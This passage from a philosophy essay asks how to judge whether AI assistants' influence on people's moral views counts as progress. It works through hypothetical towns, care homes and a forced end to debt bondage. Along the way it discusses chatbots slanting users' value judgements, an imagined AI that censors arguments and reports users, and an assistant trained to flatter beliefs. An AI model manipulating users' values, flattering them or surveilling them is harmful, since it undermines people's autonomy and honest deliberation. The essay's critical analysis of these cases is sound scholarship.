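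This version passes the legitimacy test because each conversation was fair, and fair conversations might have led all five towns to a good answer. Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in suggests a way to check whether they did. They ran it 15 times at each level of trust between people and the AI. Runs that avoided lock-in all approached the same true value, while runs that locked in ended up at different false values, determined by random early errors. Agreement between independent runs is therefore a good sign, but five towns that share an assistant are more like a single run. If towns with separately built assistants also ended up near 40%, that would be better evidence that the arguments had persuaded people on their merits.

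### What evaluators can observe and what the assistant can change

| Test | What evaluators can observe | Whether the assistant can move it | Hidden counterfactual | Hidden moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path without AI | only the town's actual views | not the path, but it can distort the data used to estimate it | the whole path | that it is bad to depart from the path |
| Endorsement | what people say about their change | yes, by changing how they judge | what they would say if they knew more | whose approval counts |
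| Legitimacy | conversations and the assistant's instructions | not records that others keep, but it can change what people think is fair | whether someone could have stopped, or would have objected | which kinds of influence are acceptable |
| Diversity | the range of views and how people respond to evidence | yes, for example by keeping a few eccentrics talking | what variety there would have been, if evaluators want to assign blame | which views are worth preserving |

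The path is the most independent of the four standards and the hardest to observe. A control group reveals a small part of it, and only for the views researchers think to measure. In Lyu and colleagues' second study, the welfare-based chatbot made people judge more by consequences but left their tendency to judge by rules about the same. The rule-based chatbot changed both tendencies. Researchers who had measured only the use of rules would have missed the welfare-based chatbot's influence. Similarly, support for the duty could be the same as it would have been without the assistant, even if people's reasons for it had changed completely.

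Legitimacy is easier to observe if evaluators have the right records. They could have learned what Teng and colleagues' chatbot was doing by reading its instructions, but a transcript of the conversation wouldn't have included them. For privacy reasons, *Who's in Charge?* couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next, so its method could miss a slant that builds up over a year.

Even complete records can be hard to judge. The same study found that in conversations that could distort users' value judgements, users nearly always asked for the AI's verdict themselves and rarely objected to it. A daughter who asks the assistant whether she is being selfish has started the conversation freely, but it isn't clear that she is directing how it affects her values.

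All four tests require moral judgement. The legitimacy test, for example, relies on liberal values, and Fuerstein thinks Jaeggi's account of progress must rely on them too. A resident who thinks children should obey their parents may not see why a daughter's self-determination matters so much. Still, evaluators can apply the legitimacy test without deciding whether the duty is right.

### A wrong that nobody has noticed

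Now suppose that support would have fallen to 40% with or without the assistant, and that the town passes the other three tests as well. Many parents have moved into care homes. Those with advanced dementia are often in severe pain but can't tell anyone, and their families, the nurses and the assistant all believe they are comfortable. People made a similar mistake as late as the 1980s, when surgeons operated on some newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors thought babies felt hardly any pain.

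The assistant hasn't moved the town off its path. Residents approve of the change after learning everything known about it, and the assistant has been fair to them. They argue about money, loneliness and careers, and would change their minds if somebody discovered the pain. They would also withdraw their approval if they were fully informed, but nobody has the information they lack. Unlike the people who suffer in Kitcher's cases of false consciousness, who could complain but accept their situation, these patients can't complain at all.

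Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to think that our own society is unknowingly guilty of serious wrongdoing. The inductive argument is that most other societies have been, so ours probably is too. The disjunctive argument is that our practices could be horribly wrong in many different ways. Even if each possible mistake is unlikely, it may be likely that we are making at least one. With 20 independent possible mistakes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 64%. At 1% each, it is 18%. The strength of this argument therefore depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows. The inductive argument doesn't need those probabilities, but one could reply that we have learned from earlier societies' mistakes.

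*Bounded Morality* describes moral growth partly as a widening of moral scope, and the care homes show what can go wrong when people's scope is too narrow. The four tests don't measure scope. The homes would fail a substantive standard that gives weight to pain, but people applying that standard would pass them too until somebody discovered the pain.

### An improvement imposed by force

In a remote district, landlords hold poor families in bondage for debts that grow faster than the families can repay them. A new government sends soldiers to free the families. It also puts an AI system on every landlord's phone. The system argues against bondage, blocks any defence of it and reports anyone who tries to bring it back. Ten years later, support for bondage among the landlords has fallen from 90% to 10%, and without the system it would still be 90%. Most of the landlords who stopped supporting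 bondage wish they hadn't.

This case fails all four tests. Opinion is far from where it would have been without AI, the people who changed their minds don't approve of the change, the government coerced them, and nobody is allowed to defend the other side. But the families are now free from bondage. The endorsement test counts only people who changed their minds, so it leaves out the families, who had always hated bondage and had the most to gain.

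Sauer would still count this as an improvement. The example is realistic, since the United States ended slavery only after defeating the slaveholding states in a war. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that any theory of progress has to fit the paradigm cases, because grasping them is part of understanding the term. If we defined progress as passing the four tests, we would risk excluding the abolition of American slavery.

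The four tests therefore don't define progress, because a town can pass all of them while a grave wrong continues, and a district can fail all of them while it improves. They can still help evaluators avoid particular errors, such as crediting an assistant with a change that would have happened anyway, or excusing manipulation because they like the result.

The failures in the district still matter because a system that can block every defence of bondage can also block complaints about the government. Sauer himself warns that moral interventions tend to start with good intentions and end with people facing guns. We can be glad that the families are free and still want the government to take its system off the landlords' phones.

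### Combining the tests

A regulator could use the four tests to decide whether an AI system may keep influencing people as it has or, in the district case, whether the government's campaign may go ahead. The regulator could require a pass on all four, accept a pass on any one, rank the tests, or treat each failure as a reason to investigate.

| Case | Require all four | Accept any one | Rank legitimacy first | Investigate each failure |
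|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | blocks | permits | permits | check what the assistant changed, then probably permit |
| Framed | blocks | permits | blocks | find out what the assistant left out |
| Held-back | blocks | permits | blocks | find out whether people have stopped reconsidering |
| Uniform | blocks | permits | permits | compare with towns that use other assistants |
| Unnoticed pain | permits | permits | permits | no failure to investigate |
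| Families freed by force | blocks | blocks | blocks | keep the families free and review the censorship |

Requiring all four permits only the town with the unnoticed pain. Accepting any one blocks only the campaign that freed the families.

The strict rule does catch most harmful changes. Suppose the tests are independent and each rejects 70% of harmful changes and 10% of good ones. Requiring a change to pass all four would block about 99% of harmful changes and 34% of good ones. Requiring only one pass would block almost no good changes, but only 24% of harmful ones. The real tests aren't independent, since a slant that wins residents' approval may also go undetected in a count of their views, so four passes are weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

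Requiring a pass on all four tests also favours doing nothing. ParetoUD, which gives every possible version of a person a veto, does too. Carroll and colleagues applied their eight objectives to five cases and marked the results as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, while warning that readers might disagree. Only constrained real-time reward received broadly favourable marks in all five, because it led to inaction every time. They add that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible where people can manage without the system. But requiring all four passes would have blocked the assistant that told residents of the town there was no evidence for the radio station's claim that a minority was poisoning the wells.

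If passing any one of the four tests were enough for a change to count as moral progress, a company could choose the one easiest to influence, which is probably endorsement. It could then train its assistant to make people pleased with whatever they have come to believe.

If the regulator ranks the tests by importance, it permits only systems that pass the top test and uses the others to choose among them. The result then depends almost entirely on which test comes first. If legitimacy comes first, the open and uniform versions pass. If diversity comes first and is measured by counting views, the framed and held-back versions pass but the uniform one fails. All four versions pass if endorsement comes first, and none pass if the path does.

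The regulator has to make a moral judgement to choose the order of the tests, and one order is unlikely to suit every case. An order that works for a town arguing about its parents may work poorly for families in bondage. Buchanan and Powell argue that there is more than one irreducible type of moral progress, and that because people are fallible about morality, we should be wary of accounts that fix its content in advance. Although they are writing about progress rather than tests, both points count against a permanent order.

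Treating each failure as a reason to investigate is the best of the four rules, because the regulator can respond to what went wrong. A false alarm wastes time and money but doesn't block a good change. Investigators still need a moral standard to decide whether the assistant's effect was good, and they shouldn't rely on the assistant to supply it. They also need a rule for the period of the investigation, since the assistant will go on talking to people. It could keep running where mistakes are easy to correct, but should stop giving advice that leads people to do things they can't undo, such as selling a parent's house.

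This rule misses the pain in the care homes because no test fails. The regulator could make such misses less likely by also investigating a random sample of changes that passed every test, and by looking especially for people who can't complain. In the care homes, this would mean asking a pain specialist to examine the patients even though their families, the nurses and the assistant all think they are comfortable.
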